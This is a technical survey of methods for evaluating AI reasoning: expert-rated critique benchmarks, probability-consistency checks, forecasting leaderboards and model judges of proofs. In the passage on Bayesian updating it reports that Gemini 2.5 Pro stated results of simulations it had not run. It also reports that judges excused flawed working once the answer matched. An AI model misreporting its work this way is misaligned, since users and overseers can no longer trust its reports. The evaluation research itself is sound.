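Strength multiplied by centrality gives the proportion of the position that the critique refutes. For example, a position might be that X and Y each have an independent 50% chance of being true, so there is a 75% chance that at least one is. If X were false, that chance would fall to 50%, a drop of a third, so a critique that attacks only X has a centrality of about 1/3. If the critique half succeeds, its strength is 0.5 and it refutes about a sixth of the position.

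Raters often can't tell whether a critique is a weak attack on a central claim or a strong attack on a minor one, so Cooper and colleagues compare only the product of the attack's strength and the claim's centrality. Raters start from that product when giving the overall rating, then adjust it for insight, clarity and errors.

### Aunt Dahlia's beliefs

One position in LMCA is an argument that claims to derive an "ought" from an "is", meaning a moral conclusion from purely descriptive premises:

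1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.
2. Everything that Aunt Dahlia believes is true.
3. So Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

Two of the critiques look much alike. In both, the objection is that the argument is valid but does not get from "is" to "ought". The reason given in one is that premise 1 already contains an "ought", and in the other that premise 2 is really a moral claim. Three experts gave the critique of premise 1 overall ratings of 0, 0 and 0.05, and the critique of premise 2 ratings of 0.95, 1 and 1.

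The experts have a good reason for the difference. Premise 1 describes Aunt Dahlia's state of mind, and it could be true even if nobody had any moral obligations. The word "ought" appears only in the report of what she believes. Premise 2 has moral consequences, because it implies that whenever she believes someone ought to do something, that person ought to do it. Without that implication, the conclusion wouldn't follow. Claude Opus 4, a model from 2025, missed the distinction and gave the critique of premise 1 a rating of 0.9.

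Premise 2 of the original argument looks like a claim about one woman's accuracy, but checking her other beliefs would do little to support it. Even if she has always been right about horses and the weather, this tells us little about Bertie's duties unless we already assume that she is as reliable about morals. The experts' verdict seems correct, and a reader can see why without knowing whether Bertie ought to marry anyone. This supports the thesis that people can judge an argument without first settling its conclusion.

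The ratings for correctness are harder to explain. Two experts gave the critique of premise 1 a 0, which under the rubric means that every statement in it is wrong, and the third gave it 0.2. Yet its statement that the argument is valid is correct, and the experts accepted its claim that the argument fails to bridge the gap when the same claim appeared in the other critique. They probably gave nearly all the weight to the mistaken reason. This is understandable, but raters from outside the group might have applied the rubric more literally.

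### Scores and the ceiling of 85

To measure how far two sets of ratings differ, Cooper and colleagues' 2025 paper uses this formula, in which each term is the absolute difference between the two ratings:

difference = 0.5 × overall + 0.2 × (centrality × strength) + 0.1 × clarity + 0.1 × correctness + 0.05 × dead weight + 0.05 × single issue

For the critique of premise 1, Claude Opus 4 differed from Emery Cooper, the main rater, by 0.9 on the overall rating, 0.9 on the product and 1 on correctness. With weights of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, these differences add up to 0.73. Chi Nguyen, another expert, differed from Cooper by a total of only 0.045. If the human rater finds a critique too unclear, only clarity and the overall rating count, with equal weight.

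The current leaderboard uses a simpler score, which Epoch AI describes as the Pearson correlation between a model's overall ratings and the experts' average overall ratings, multiplied by 100. The correlation is 1 if the two sets of ratings, plotted against each other, lie exactly on a rising straight line, and 0 if they have no linear relationship.

A perfect judge of arguments wouldn't score 100, because the experts' ratings contain noise. Cooper and colleagues estimate from how closely the experts agree that the best possible ratings would score about 85. If each expert rating is the critique's true quality plus random error, the correlation between true quality and the ratings is the square root of the share of the ratings' variance that comes from true quality. Under this model, a ceiling of 85 means that about 72% of the variance comes from true quality (√0.72 ≈ 0.85) and the other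 28% is noise.

This calculation counts anything the raters have in common as true quality. Suppose instead that 60% of the variance comes from true quality, 12% from a taste that all the raters share, and 28% from random error. The raters would agree just as much, and the estimated ceiling would still be 85. But a judge who responded only to true quality would score √0.60 × 100, or about 77, and a model would have to learn the raters' taste to score higher.

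### The Conceptual Reasoning Index

LMCA has a 60% weight in the Conceptual Reasoning Index (CRI), which Cooper and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, built in collaboration with Anthropic. Two other benchmarks have a weight of 20% each. One of these, ACCoRD, tests whether a model's stated probabilities and preferences are consistent.

The other is DTBench, a set of 407 multiple-choice questions about decision theory, the study of how to choose well. The questions cover situations in which someone can predict the model's behaviour or the model interacts with near copies of itself. Caspar Oesterheld, who has published on decision theory, wrote the vast majority of them, and Cooper independently checked them all.

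DTBench is closer to an answer key than to a set of ratings, because experts who disagree about which decision theory is right can still agree on what follows from a given theory in a given situation. The index therefore excludes another 130 questions about models' attitudes to decision theory. Cooper and colleagues expect that a model that answered every question correctly would score 100 or very close to it, and Claude Fable 5 already gets 98% of the questions right.

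The estimated ceiling for the whole index is therefore

0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91.

As of August 10, 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had the best score, 73.6 ± 2.1 points. Since models have little left to gain on DTBench, most of the remaining gap must come from LMCA and ACCoRD. Cooper and colleagues loosely estimate that LMCA will start to saturate around August 2027. From then on, small differences between models will be hard to tell from noise in the human ratings.

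### Whether the raters share a taste

Cooper rated all but 16 of LMCA's 1,461 arguments. There are only 2,140 ratings in total, so at least 782 of the arguments, more than half, have just one. Four of the raters, Cooper, Oesterheld, Nguyen and Alexander Kastner, are colleagues at Redwood Research, so if they agree, it could be because they have learned to favour the same kind of argument. They also wrote some of the critiques, and in the earlier release their long critiques almost always received high ratings. The rating software hid each critique's author, but the raters could often guess whether a model had written it.

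Cooper and colleagues tested agreement on 52 critiques. Four people rated all of them and two more rated some, without seeing one another's ratings. They then discussed their differences for seven or eight hours. They were supposed to change a rating only for a reason to do with the argument, not merely because others disagreed. Raters follow a similar procedure elsewhere in the dataset, where the original rating always stays on record.

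The experts agreed with one another more than GPT-5, the best model at the time, agreed with them. By the formula above, the raters' initial ratings differed from the final group average by 0.081 to 0.127 and their final ratings by 0.058 to 0.069, while GPT-5's ratings differed from it by 0.169. This comparison favours the raters, because the average includes their own final ratings. A fairer test uses the 209 critiques in the wider dataset that Oesterheld and Cooper had both rated. Oesterheld's ratings differed from Cooper's first ratings by 0.139, and GPT-5's differed from them by 0.208.

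The test also suggests that single ratings are fairly noisy. Cooper's first ratings of the 52 critiques differed from the final average by 0.123. After she double-checked most of them, but before any discussion, the difference fell to 0.077. Much of the error in a single rating may come from carelessness that raters can fix by checking again, rather than from lasting disagreement.

The raters agreed closely about the strength of one critique even though they held opposite views on whether its conclusion was true, so they were evidently not just rewarding critiques they agreed with. This is the best evidence against the charge that their agreement reflects shared taste. But people who disagree about conclusions can still have the same idea of what a good argument looks like, particularly if they work together. A common cause of disagreement in the test was how much detail a critique needs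 to refute a position, and colleagues could easily settle on a shared convention about that.

Most of the large disagreements shrank to 0.3 or less after discussion, but three stayed large. One was over a critique of the position that only interference by other people can make someone less free, so poverty doesn't. The critique compares someone born without legs to someone whose government removed their legs at birth, and suggests that it is odd to call only the second person unfree. The paper reports overall ratings of 0.35, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.78 for this critique. A rater's estimate depends on whether she finds the comparison compelling, which is close to whether she accepts the critique's conclusion.

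Another example concerns a proposal to make every residential district match the country's ethnic proportions, by relocating households if necessary. The critique objects that people have a right to choose where they live. The printed ratings range from 0.13 to 0.70. The raters disagreed about how far the proposal had already taken this objection into account, and the text doesn't settle the question. Cooper and colleagues conclude that rating arguments instead of conclusions makes judgements much less subjective but can't make them fully objective. They also accept that different raters might have produced different results.

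The raters may agree because arguments are easier to judge in context, as Cooper and colleagues' thesis implies, or because they have similar tastes. Researchers could test this by asking philosophers who hold opposing views and don't work together to rate the same critiques with the same rubric, before discussing them. If the philosophers agreed as closely as the Redwood researchers do, shared taste would be a much less likely explanation.

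## Consistency and forecast outcomes as standards for uncertain reasoning

An evaluator can find some mistakes without consulting experts or knowing the answer. Suppose a model assigns a 30% chance to rain in Boston tomorrow and, in another conversation, a 40% chance to rain in both Boston and New York that day. Whenever it rains in both cities, it rains in Boston, so rain in both can't be more likely than rain in Boston. At least one of the figures is wrong, whatever the weather turns out to be.

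A set of stated probabilities is consistent if it breaks no rule of logic or probability. For example, P(A) must be at least P(A and B) for any events A and B. To check consistency, an evaluator only needs to know how the events are logically related.

### The sure-loss argument

The traditional argument for obeying these rules, from Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, is that someone who breaks them will accept a set of bets, called a Dutch book, that loses money whatever happens.

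Let A be rain in Boston and B rain in New York, and suppose an agent assigns P(A) = 0.3 and P(A and B) = 0.4. Each bet pays its holder 1 if the event happens and nothing otherwise. The agent buys a bet on "A and B" for 0.40 and sells a bet on A for 0.30, so she is now down 0.10.

| Weather | She receives | She pays out | Total, with the 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain in both cities | 1 | 1 | −0.10 |
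| Rain in Boston only | 0 | 1 | −1.10 |
| No rain in Boston | 0 | 0 | −0.10 |

She loses at least 0.10 in every case. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) presents de Finetti's theorem that stated probabilities avoid every sure loss if and only if some probability distribution fits them all. A search for sure losses therefore finds every inconsistency among the events it covers.

The argument needs several premises, and people have disputed all of them.

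The Dutch book argument assumes that an agent will buy or sell a bet at a price equal to her probability. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, call this the fair-price assumption. But a cautious person who thinks an event has a 40% chance might pay only 0.35 for the bet and refuse to sell it for less than 0.45. This objection is weaker for people when the stakes are small. A language model has no money to lose, and its stated probabilities may not be beliefs, as Andrews and Sarkar (2026) acknowledge in *Dutch Books for Language Models*. An evaluator can reply that users rely on the stated numbers, so the numbers should be consistent whether or not the model believes them.

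The argument also assumes that someone who would accept each bet alone will accept them together. An alert agent might buy the bet on both cities, see that selling the other bet would guarantee a loss, and decline to sell it. She would avoid the loss, but her probabilities would still be inconsistent.

Another premise is that exposure to a sure loss reveals a fault in the agent's beliefs. Critics object that losing money is a practical problem. If someone fined people for believing that grass is green, the belief would be expensive but still true. Defenders answer that the bets only expose an existing fault, since the agent puts a higher price on a bet that pays in fewer cases. This answer seems right for the rain example, where the mistake is obvious without any money. It is less obviously right for someone who rejects a more complicated rule of probability.

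Finally, the probabilities must belong to one agent with one body of information. Two forecasters can disagree about the rain without either being irrational. It is debatable whether a model in two separate conversations counts as one agent. Andrews recommends giving the model a fixed role, such as weather forecaster, and testing consistency only within that role.

### ACCoRD

ACCoRD, one of the three benchmarks in the Conceptual Reasoning Index, applies consistency rules to conceptual questions. Models generated close to 14,000 constraints of 18 types, and an automated pipeline checked them. For each constraint, the model being tested gives probabilities or an order of preference. For example, one instance of the model might give P(A) while another gives P(A and B).

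Cooper and colleagues checked and approved 567 of the constraints themselves, and only those count towards the index. This check matters because a constraint can be wrong. For example, if a question about "A and B" words A slightly differently from the question about A alone, a model could have a good reason to violate the constraint.

Violations lower a model's score on a scale where 100 means perfect consistency and 0 is the score for random guessing. In August 2026 the best models still scored well below 100. Cooper and colleagues are very uncertain about when that will change. If a model answers a set of questions inconsistently, they consider that a good reason not to trust its reasoning about those questions by default.

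### Measuring the size of a violation

Andrews and Sarkar measure inconsistency by the largest profit that someone betting against the model could guarantee for each unit staked, because counting broken rules would treat small and large violations alike. In the rain example, staking half a unit on each bet guarantees a profit of 0.05. The smallest change that would make the probabilities consistent is also 0.05, which moves both to 0.35.

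In one test, 15 models used 60 days of a stock's past returns to estimate the probabilities of 14 related events concerning its next-day return. Each model answered each question in a fresh session. In one especially bad case, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 to a small fall, 0.3833 to a small rise, and 0.8167 to one or the other, although the first two add up to only 0.7833.

The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. Even the lower figure is too large to come from rounding. GPT-OSS-120B gave the same answer on all five attempts for 95% of questions, so random variation explains little of its inconsistency. Irrelevant remarks, including a note that the user's phone battery was at 70%, increased the inconsistency. Asking about all 14 events at once almost eliminated it.

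Filbry and colleagues found the same contrast with questions about real future events. When each question had its own conversation, they could construct a sure loss from more than half of the scenarios for almost every combination of model and rule. When the questions shared a single conversation, the share fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma 4 31B. The models can evidently apply the rules to answers already in the conversation. The single-conversation test is also easier to pass, because a model can make its later answers consistent with a bad first one.

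The better models now rarely break simple consistency rules. *OptimismBench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini Flash 3 never gave "A and B" a higher probability than A in English, while Claude Haiku 4.5 did so 5% of the time and Mistral Large 10%. All five did much worse on dose-response monotonicity, which requires a forecast to keep moving in one direction as some quantity increases. Their forecasts reversed direction in 28–33% of cases.

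### Reasoning through an unknown

Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested a harder rule, the law of total probability. Suppose a model decides from a news source's record that there is a 70% chance that the source is careful. It thinks a claim is 90% likely to be true if the source is careful and 50% likely if not. The claim's overall probability must then be

0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.78.

If the model says 0.70 when asked directly, its answers conflict. Potash measures the gap in log-odds, ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), which gives more weight to differences near 0 and 1. Here the gap is about 0.42.

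Across 90 items, the average gap was 0.08 for GPT-6.1 Sol and 0.12 for Claude Opus 5.5, less than two percentage points in each case. It was 0.26 for both Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3, and 0.37 for Claude Haiku 5.5. Longer reasoning was not associated with smaller gaps.

Potash also asked some questions in three wordings. GLM's gaps mostly scattered around zero across wordings, so averaging several answers would reduce them. Gemini's gaps persisted, which suggests that its judgements really conflict.

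These items have a computable correct answer, so Potash could also compare consistency with accuracy. For every model, larger gaps went with larger errors (rank correlations between 0.40 and 0.62). Some of this correlation is unavoidable, because two conflicting answers can't both be right. The gap doesn't show which answer to discard, though. When the gap was large, Gemini's direct answer was usually worse, while for Haiku the answer built from its parts had the larger average error.

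### Updating on evidence

To test whether models follow Bayes' rule as evidence arrives, Filbry and colleagues invented worlds with eight classes of protein. A model received starting probabilities for the classes and the probability of each experimental result for each class, then updated its probabilities after each of six experiments. A program computed the correct probabilities.

With reasoning switched off, every model ended up giving the true class at least 30 percentage points less probability than the program did. Reasoning brought the modern models close to the correct probabilities. In a harder version that needed simulation, Gemini 2.5 Pro set up the problem properly but reported the output of simulations it hadn't run. It did well once it could run code.

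Six experiments is a short sequence, and *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found that models' roughly Bayesian updating deteriorates over extended interactions. Larger models seem to follow Bayes' rule more closely, at least among models that have only been pretrained. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found that a measure of agreement with the rule correlated strongly with the logarithm of model size (r = 0.906).

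### Consistent and wrong

Suppose an event happens 20% of the time, and a forecaster always gives it a probability of 0.9 and gives its not happening 0.1. Her probabilities add up to 1, so no set of bets at those odds can guarantee her a loss, but 0.9 is far too high.

At least one probability in an inconsistent set must be wrong, but a set can be consistent even if every probability in it is wrong. For example, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) point out in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* that answering 50% to every question passes several of their ten checks.

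Consistency can be a useful sign of accuracy. Among the forecasting systems that Paleka and colleagues tested, violations of the rule P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) correlated with forecasting error at 0.92 on one set of questions and 0.71 on another. Violations of the rule that the probabilities of an event and its opposite must sum to 1 were much less informative, with correlations of 0.60 and −0.36. Andrews and Sarkar found a rank correlation of 0.91 between inconsistency and error across 15 models, although the training data for some models may have included the outcomes.

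Better models are probably better at both consistency and accuracy, so making a given model more consistent needn't make it more accurate. Paleka and colleagues tested this by adjusting a model's forecasts on related questions to remove conflicts between them. The model became more consistent on the rules they had targeted, but its accuracy didn't reliably improve, and neither did its consistency on other rules. Training a model only for consistency could therefore produce forecasts that agree with each other but are inaccurate.

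### Proper scoring rules

To tell the forecaster who says 0.9 from one who says 0.2, an evaluator has to wait for outcomes. The usual measure is the Brier score,

(p − o)²,

where p is the forecast and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. As *AIA Forecaster* (2025) notes, someone who always says 0.5 scores 0.25.

If the event really happens 20% of the time, the expected scores are:

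- For a forecast of 0.9: 0.2 × (0.9 − 1)² + 0.8 × 0.9² = 0.002 + 0.648 = 0.65
- For a forecast of 0.2: 0.2 × (0.2 − 1)² + 0.8 × 0.2² = 0.128 + 0.032 = 0.16

More generally, if the true probability is q, the expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The forecaster can't change q(1 − q), which reflects the event's unpredictability, so she does best by setting p equal to q. A scoring rule is strictly proper if stating one's real probability always gives a better expected score than stating any other. The absolute difference between p and o isn't proper. Under that rule, when q is 0.2, saying 0.2 has an expected score of 0.32, while saying 0 has a better one of 0.20, so a forecaster would gain by exaggerating.

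The Brier score also supports the rules of probability without relying on bets. If the forecaster in the rain example changes both her probabilities to 0.35, the total of her two scores falls from 0.85 to 0.845 if it rains in both cities, from 0.65 to 0.545 if it rains only in Boston, and from 0.25 to 0.245 if Boston stays dry, so her inconsistent pair was certain to do worse. This argument avoids the fair-price assumption but assumes that squared error is a good measure of inaccuracy.

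### Models against human forecasters

ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, continually tests forecasts against outcomes. According to Epoch AI, it takes some questions from prediction markets and similar sites and generates others from databases, such as those of economic statistics. It converts Brier scores, adjusted for difficulty, into an index on which perfect forecasts score 100 and uninformed guesses score 50.

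The human benchmark is the median forecast of superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute announced that models had probably matched it (*AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*). Lightning Rod's *AI reaches human superforecaster range* cites one leaderboard on which the superforecasters still led with 69.3, but the company's own model scored 67.7 and several systems fell within the humans' margin of error.

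The comparison is less reliable than it looks from the scores, because the superforecasters last made predictions for the benchmark in 2024, on different questions, and the institute has to extrapolate from those results. It acknowledges that the extrapolation grows less reliable with time, and it planned a new round of human forecasts for fall 2026.

Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the outcome, but its objections are reasonable. The company's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* argues that if developers enter enough systems, one will eventually beat the human score by chance. Its *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* reports that four Google DeepMind models were ahead of the superforecasters on the preliminary board in March 2026, but only one was ahead by April, after more questions had resolved. At that point the superforecasters'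 Brier score on market questions was about 0.039, compared with 0.059 for the best AI system.

Some systems may also be doing little forecasting of their own. ForecastBench supplies the current market price with each market question, so a system can do well by copying it. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis, found that after correcting for the number of tests, none of the 527 forecasters tested by August 11 had beaten that price, and neither had the superforecasters.

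Results elsewhere are less favourable to models. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes figures from the forecasting site Metaculus. In May 2026, ordinary models there were approaching the accuracy of the combined forecast of all users but remained far from that of the professionals. These figures exclude systems built specially for forecasting. Overall, the best systems seem close to superforecasters on the kinds of question in ForecastBench, but there is less evidence about questions with little data.

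### The limits of outcomes

A single outcome is weak evidence of a forecast's quality. If an event with a 20% chance happens, a forecaster who said 0.9 has a squared error of 0.01 and one who said 0.2 has a squared error of 0.64, so the worse forecaster gets the better score one time in five. Distinguishing closer forecasts takes many more questions. If the true probability is 0.2, a forecaster who says 0.2 has an expected advantage of only 0.01 over one who says 0.3, and the average difference would reach twice its standard error after about 250 independent questions.

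Even a long forecasting record measures only how good a system's probabilities are. A system that copies a market price can have an excellent record while writing nonsense in its reasoning trace, so an evaluator still has to read a piece of reasoning to judge it.

Someone also has to word each question and decide how it resolved. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* quotes a market question on whether July 2026 will be the warmest July on record. Whoever writes that question has to specify which temperature record counts. Paleka and colleagues used a language model with internet access to resolve questions they had generated from news articles, and estimated that it got fewer than 5% wrong. Errors at that rate could worsen the best forecasters' scores more than their own mistakes do. If an event forecast at 0.9 happens but is recorded as not happening, the score for that forecast changes from 0.01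 to 0.81.

Evaluators can get quick results by asking about events that have already happened, but a model may know the answer from its training data or find it in a search. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of claims that AI matches human forecasters, describes a system that scored 0.108 against the superforecasters' 0.111 (lower is better) on questions that had already resolved. Leaked information could easily account for a lead that small. Telling a model to ignore what it knows about later events doesn't make it forecast as if it didn't know, according to research cited in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026).

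Questions about the distant future avoid leakage but take too long to resolve. Consistency checks give results immediately, so Paleka and colleagues built 3,000 checks from questions that resolve by 2028. Andrews and Sarkar asked for stock forecasts two, five and ten years ahead and found average guaranteed profits of 0.007 to 0.008 per unit staked from betting against the forecasts. These profits show that some of the forecasts were wrong, without waiting years for the trading days in question. However, the test cannot detect forecasts that are wrong but consistent with each other.

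## Language models as judges of reasoning

Consistency checks and forecast outcomes do not assess the reasoning in a trace, and experts are too slow and expensive to read most of what models write. Developers therefore often have another language model grade the reasoning. These model judges also make mistakes, which an evaluator has to measure before interpreting the grades.

### Setting up a judge

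In the simplest setup, a model judge receives a problem, a solution, and an instruction to grade the solution. Evaluators can add a reference solution, a marking scheme, examples of graded work, and guidance on how strictly to mark. They can also run the judge several times and combine the grades.

*Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025) tested which of these additions help. Three models each wrote proofs for 145 competition problems, and five experts marked the 435 proofs from 0 to 7. Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted a marking scheme for each problem from the reference solution. One scheme, for a problem about the roots of a polynomial, gives one point for simplifying the problem and two for each of three main steps, and caps the score at five if the key lemma is flawed. The experts treated the schemes as guides, so they could give credit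 for other valid approaches.

The table shows the average gap between a judge's mark and the experts' mark.

| What the judge received | o3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Problem and proof only | 1.68 | 2.84 |
| Also a reference solution | 1.33 | 2.74 |
| Also a marking scheme | 1.07 | 1.30 |
| Also both | 0.96 | 1.36 |

The marking scheme made the most difference. Without any help, the judges scored proofs too high, especially bad ones. On proofs that experts gave 0 to 2 points, o3's scores averaged 1.7 points higher than the experts'.

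The final system, ProofGrader, runs o3 five times with both aids and takes the median mark, which reduces the average gap to 0.926. Repetition helps little because it removes only random variation, and the judge makes many of the same mistakes every time. ProofGrader came within one point of the experts' mark on 77.7% of proofs, while two experts marking the same proof came within one point of each other 87.5% of the time.

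Some of ProofGrader's agreement with the experts comes from using the same marking scheme. It became less accurate when Ma and colleagues gave it a different scheme for the same problem. It also sometimes gave credit to proofs that followed the scheme's structure but relied on false claims. Still, it is useful for choosing among attempts. When it chose from 16 proofs by o3 for each of 29 problems, experts gave its choices an average mark of 4.14. A perfect selector would have averaged 4.62, and an o3 judge that could only pass or fail each proof averaged 2.48.

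### Small judges and frontier judges

In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) compared six models as pass/fail judges of olympiad-level proofs that people had already graded. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of correct proofs a judge accepts and the share of flawed proofs it rejects. A judge that accepts every proof scores 50%, whatever share of the proofs is correct.

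The scores ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B, a small open model, to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The small models were up to 25% less likely than frontier models to give the same verdict three times in a row. They also accepted flawed proofs 13.3 percentage points more often on average, but were no more likely to reject correct ones.

The prompt's wording mattered as much as the choice of model, so a published accuracy figure applies to a model together with its prompt. One prompt that required strict step-by-step checking lowered GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy by 27.3 points, mainly because it made the model reject correct proofs.

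Naik and colleagues noticed that judges often implicitly repaired flawed proofs. In one case, GPT-OSS-120B supplied a missing justification and then passed the proof. An automated search for better prompts found one that uses this tendency by asking the judge to repair the proof and then fail it if the repair was more than trivial. Their final method combines 12 runs using eight different prompts, and accepts a proof if at least eight runs do. It raised the small models' balanced accuracy by up to 9.1 points, which brought Qwen3.5-35B close to the frontier models.

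### Olympiad proofs with planted errors

Judges did worse in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, October 2026). The researchers damaged specific parts of correct solutions to the six 2025 USAMO problems so that each solution should lose specific points. Two experts marked the resulting 48 solutions from 0 to 7.

The study measures agreement with a weighted kappa, which penalizes each disagreement by the square of its size, so a seven-point gap counts 49 times as much as a one-point gap. The experts' agreement with each other was 0.76. Even with the marking scheme and reference solution, every model tested on these solutions scored below 0.70, a threshold sometimes used for automated marking in education. Without that material, the best score was 0.53. A few small models, including GPT-5-mini, did better without it, as they often could not follow it.

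Planted errors are probably harder to catch than the errors in a model's own failed proofs, because a failed proof often goes wrong in several places, while a solution with a planted error reads like a good one apart from that error. The exact figures are uncertain, since all 48 solutions come from six problems.

Ospanov and colleagues improved some judges by having them argue for each of the eight possible marks and then rate how fair each argument was. Gemini 3 Pro Preview's kappa was 0.63 with this method, up from 0.46 with a majority vote of 16 runs using ProofGrader's prompt. DeepSeek V4 Flash's kappa was 0.66 with both methods.

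### Right answers with broken reasoning

Sun and colleagues, whose study supplied the toy-car problem, built the VAIR (Valid-Answer-Invalid-Reasoning) dataset to separate checking the reasoning from checking the answer. It contains 1,001 solutions to mathematics problems, each with the right answer and one of four kinds of reasoning flaw.

| Flaw | How the researchers made it | Solutions |
|---|---|---|
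| Missing premise | They deleted a fact from the problem that the solution still uses. | 258 |
| Shuffled reasoning | They put the steps in random order. | 259 |
| Missing reasoning | They deleted a step that the argument needs. | 228 |
| Circular reasoning | A model wrote a solution that asserts the answer without deriving it. | 256 |

Nine models graded the solutions from 0 to 3, and any grade below 3 counted as catching the flaw. OpenAI's o1, from 2024, caught 25.2% of the flaws, GPT-5 caught 51.6%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 78.9%. Claude Fable 5 caught the most, at 83.4%.

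These problems were not hard for the models. Each of the nine solved at least 94.7% of the originals, gave full marks to at least 90.5% of the correct solutions, and caught at least 97.4% of the flawed solutions with wrong answers.

The 195 human participants caught 74.5% of the flaws in VAIR solutions, not much below the 80.8% of problems they solved correctly themselves. They caught a larger share than most of the models did, but they saw only grade-school problems, while the models also graded harder competition problems, on which the models did worse. People were also more likely to mark down a correct solution, giving full marks to only 83.1% of them. The average of the rates for catching flaws and accepting correct solutions is 78.8% for people and at least 87% for Claude Fable 5, so the best model was the better judge overall, even though it graded harder problems.

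Models trained specifically to score steps still miss many flaws. Three such models caught between 41.6% and 67.8% of the flaws in VAIR. Sun and colleagues suggest that automatic training labels may be part of the cause, because a strong model can often reach the right answer from a bad step.

### Whether judges just confirm the answer

Sun and colleagues argue that models judging a solution often solve the problem themselves, see that their answer matches the solution's, and then accept the working despite its errors. They call this answer confirmation bias.

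Some of the judges' traces fit this description. In one problem, Henry makes two stops on a 60-mile bike trip, the first after 20 miles and the second 15 miles before the end. The student subtracts 20 from 60 to get 40, then writes that Henry travelled 25 miles between the stops, without subtracting the 15. DeepSeek-R1 identified the gap but concluded that the student must have done the subtraction "internally". In another case, GPT-5.4 recalculated every quantity in a shuffled solution, called the order "not ideal", and gave the solution full marks.

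To see how common this was, the researchers had Claude Haiku 5.5 classify the judges' traces. Many showed the judge solving the problem first, and many showed it excusing or overlooking the flaw. But Haiku's labels matched a human's only about 74% of the time, and a trace may not describe how the judge reached its verdict.

The researchers therefore examined the activations of four open models. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's activations as input, to tell valid solutions from flawed ones. For one model, the probe was 89% accurate on solutions that the model had graded correctly, but worse than chance on flawed solutions that the model had graded as valid. The probe had trained only on cases where the model's verdict was right, so it may have learned to predict the verdict instead of the solution's validity. However, a second probe trained on all the cases still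 did little better than chance on the flawed solutions that the model had graded as valid. The model's activations therefore seem not to have represented those flaws in any form that a simple probe could detect.

In the last test, the researchers took flawed solutions that each model had accepted and added 1 to the final answer. The models then rejected between 50.5% and 87.3% of them, depending on the model. Copying only the activations for the wrong answer into the original run had a similar effect. This shows that the right answer helped the flawed solutions pass. The judges may still have checked the steps, because a careful judge that had missed the original flaw would also reject a solution whose last line no longer follows. When a model kept its verdict, it accepted a wrong answer, which a judge that only checked the final answer wouldn't do.

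Sun and colleagues accept that the right answer is only part of the explanation, because models catch most circular solutions but miss many with a deleted step.

### Whether a missing step is an error

The human graders did little better than chance on solutions with a deleted step. This may be because people are bad at noticing gaps, or because many of the graders saw the gap and didn't mind it. The second explanation is possible because, although the rubric mentions "logical leaps" as a reason for a low grade, none of its six worked examples shows a solution with a step removed.

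In the problem about Henry's trip, almost any reader can see that 40 − 15 = 25, so the solution would probably pass under a rule like VersaPRM's, which accepts a step that a reader can verify with a simple calculation. A teacher who wants pupils to show their working would mark it down. Both standards are reasonable, and Sun and colleagues chose the stricter one without giving an example of it. Their label for these items correctly records that someone deleted a step, but whether the deletion makes the reasoning invalid depends on the reader.

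Full marks are harder to justify in the other categories. A shuffled solution gets a 1 in one worked example, and a solution with an invented premise gets a 0 in another, so a judge that awards full marks in such cases contradicts its instructions.

The weaker judges miss many errors even when the disputed items are set aside. GPT-5 gave full marks to about 484 of the 1,001 flawed solutions. At most 228 of these had a missing step, so it missed at least 256 of the other 773, or 33%. By the same calculation, o1 missed at least 67%. Claude Fable 5 gave full marks to only about 166, so all of its misses could be solutions with a missing step. Its score of 83.4% may therefore understate how well it catches indisputable errors.

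### Judging one's own family

If judges favour solutions by their own model or its relatives, they could distort comparisons between developers. Ma and colleagues tested single-run judges for this bias. The table shows how far, on average, each judge's marks were above or below the experts'.

| Judge | Proofs by o3 | Proofs by Gemini 2.5 Pro | Proofs by DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | −0.37 | +0.31 | −0.07 |
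| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −0.09 | +1.42 | +0.45 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | +0.23 | +0.96 | +0.99 |

Each judge had its largest average error on its own family's proofs, but the error was not always in their favour. Gemini scored its own family's proofs much too high, while o3, the judge on which ProofGrader is based, scored its own too low. DeepSeek-R1 scored its own proofs too high by about as much as it did Gemini's. All three judges scored Gemini's proofs too high, so those proofs may look better than they are.

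*QEDBENCH* (2026), a study of university-level proofs, reports that judges favored their own model family only slightly, after adjusting for the human marks and each judge's general strictness. Their leniency varied much more between fields of mathematics. The mix of topics in a test may therefore bias its results more than using a judge from one of the competing families.

### A judge trained on expert ratings

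Mathematical proofs have marking schemes, but for philosophical arguments the best available standard is usually a set of expert ratings. One such set is LMCA, which covers critiques of short argumentative texts. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, from the same group, describes an attempt to train a judge on those ratings.

The researchers used Qwen 3.6-27B, a small open model, which reads a critique and rates it from 0 to 9 without writing any reasoning first. They average the ten digits, weighting each by the probability the model gives it. In training, they rewarded the model for putting its probability near the expert's rating, so a near miss lost less reward than a large one. When they tested how well the model ranked critiques it hadn't seen, training had closed about half of the gap between the original model and Claude Opus 4.8.

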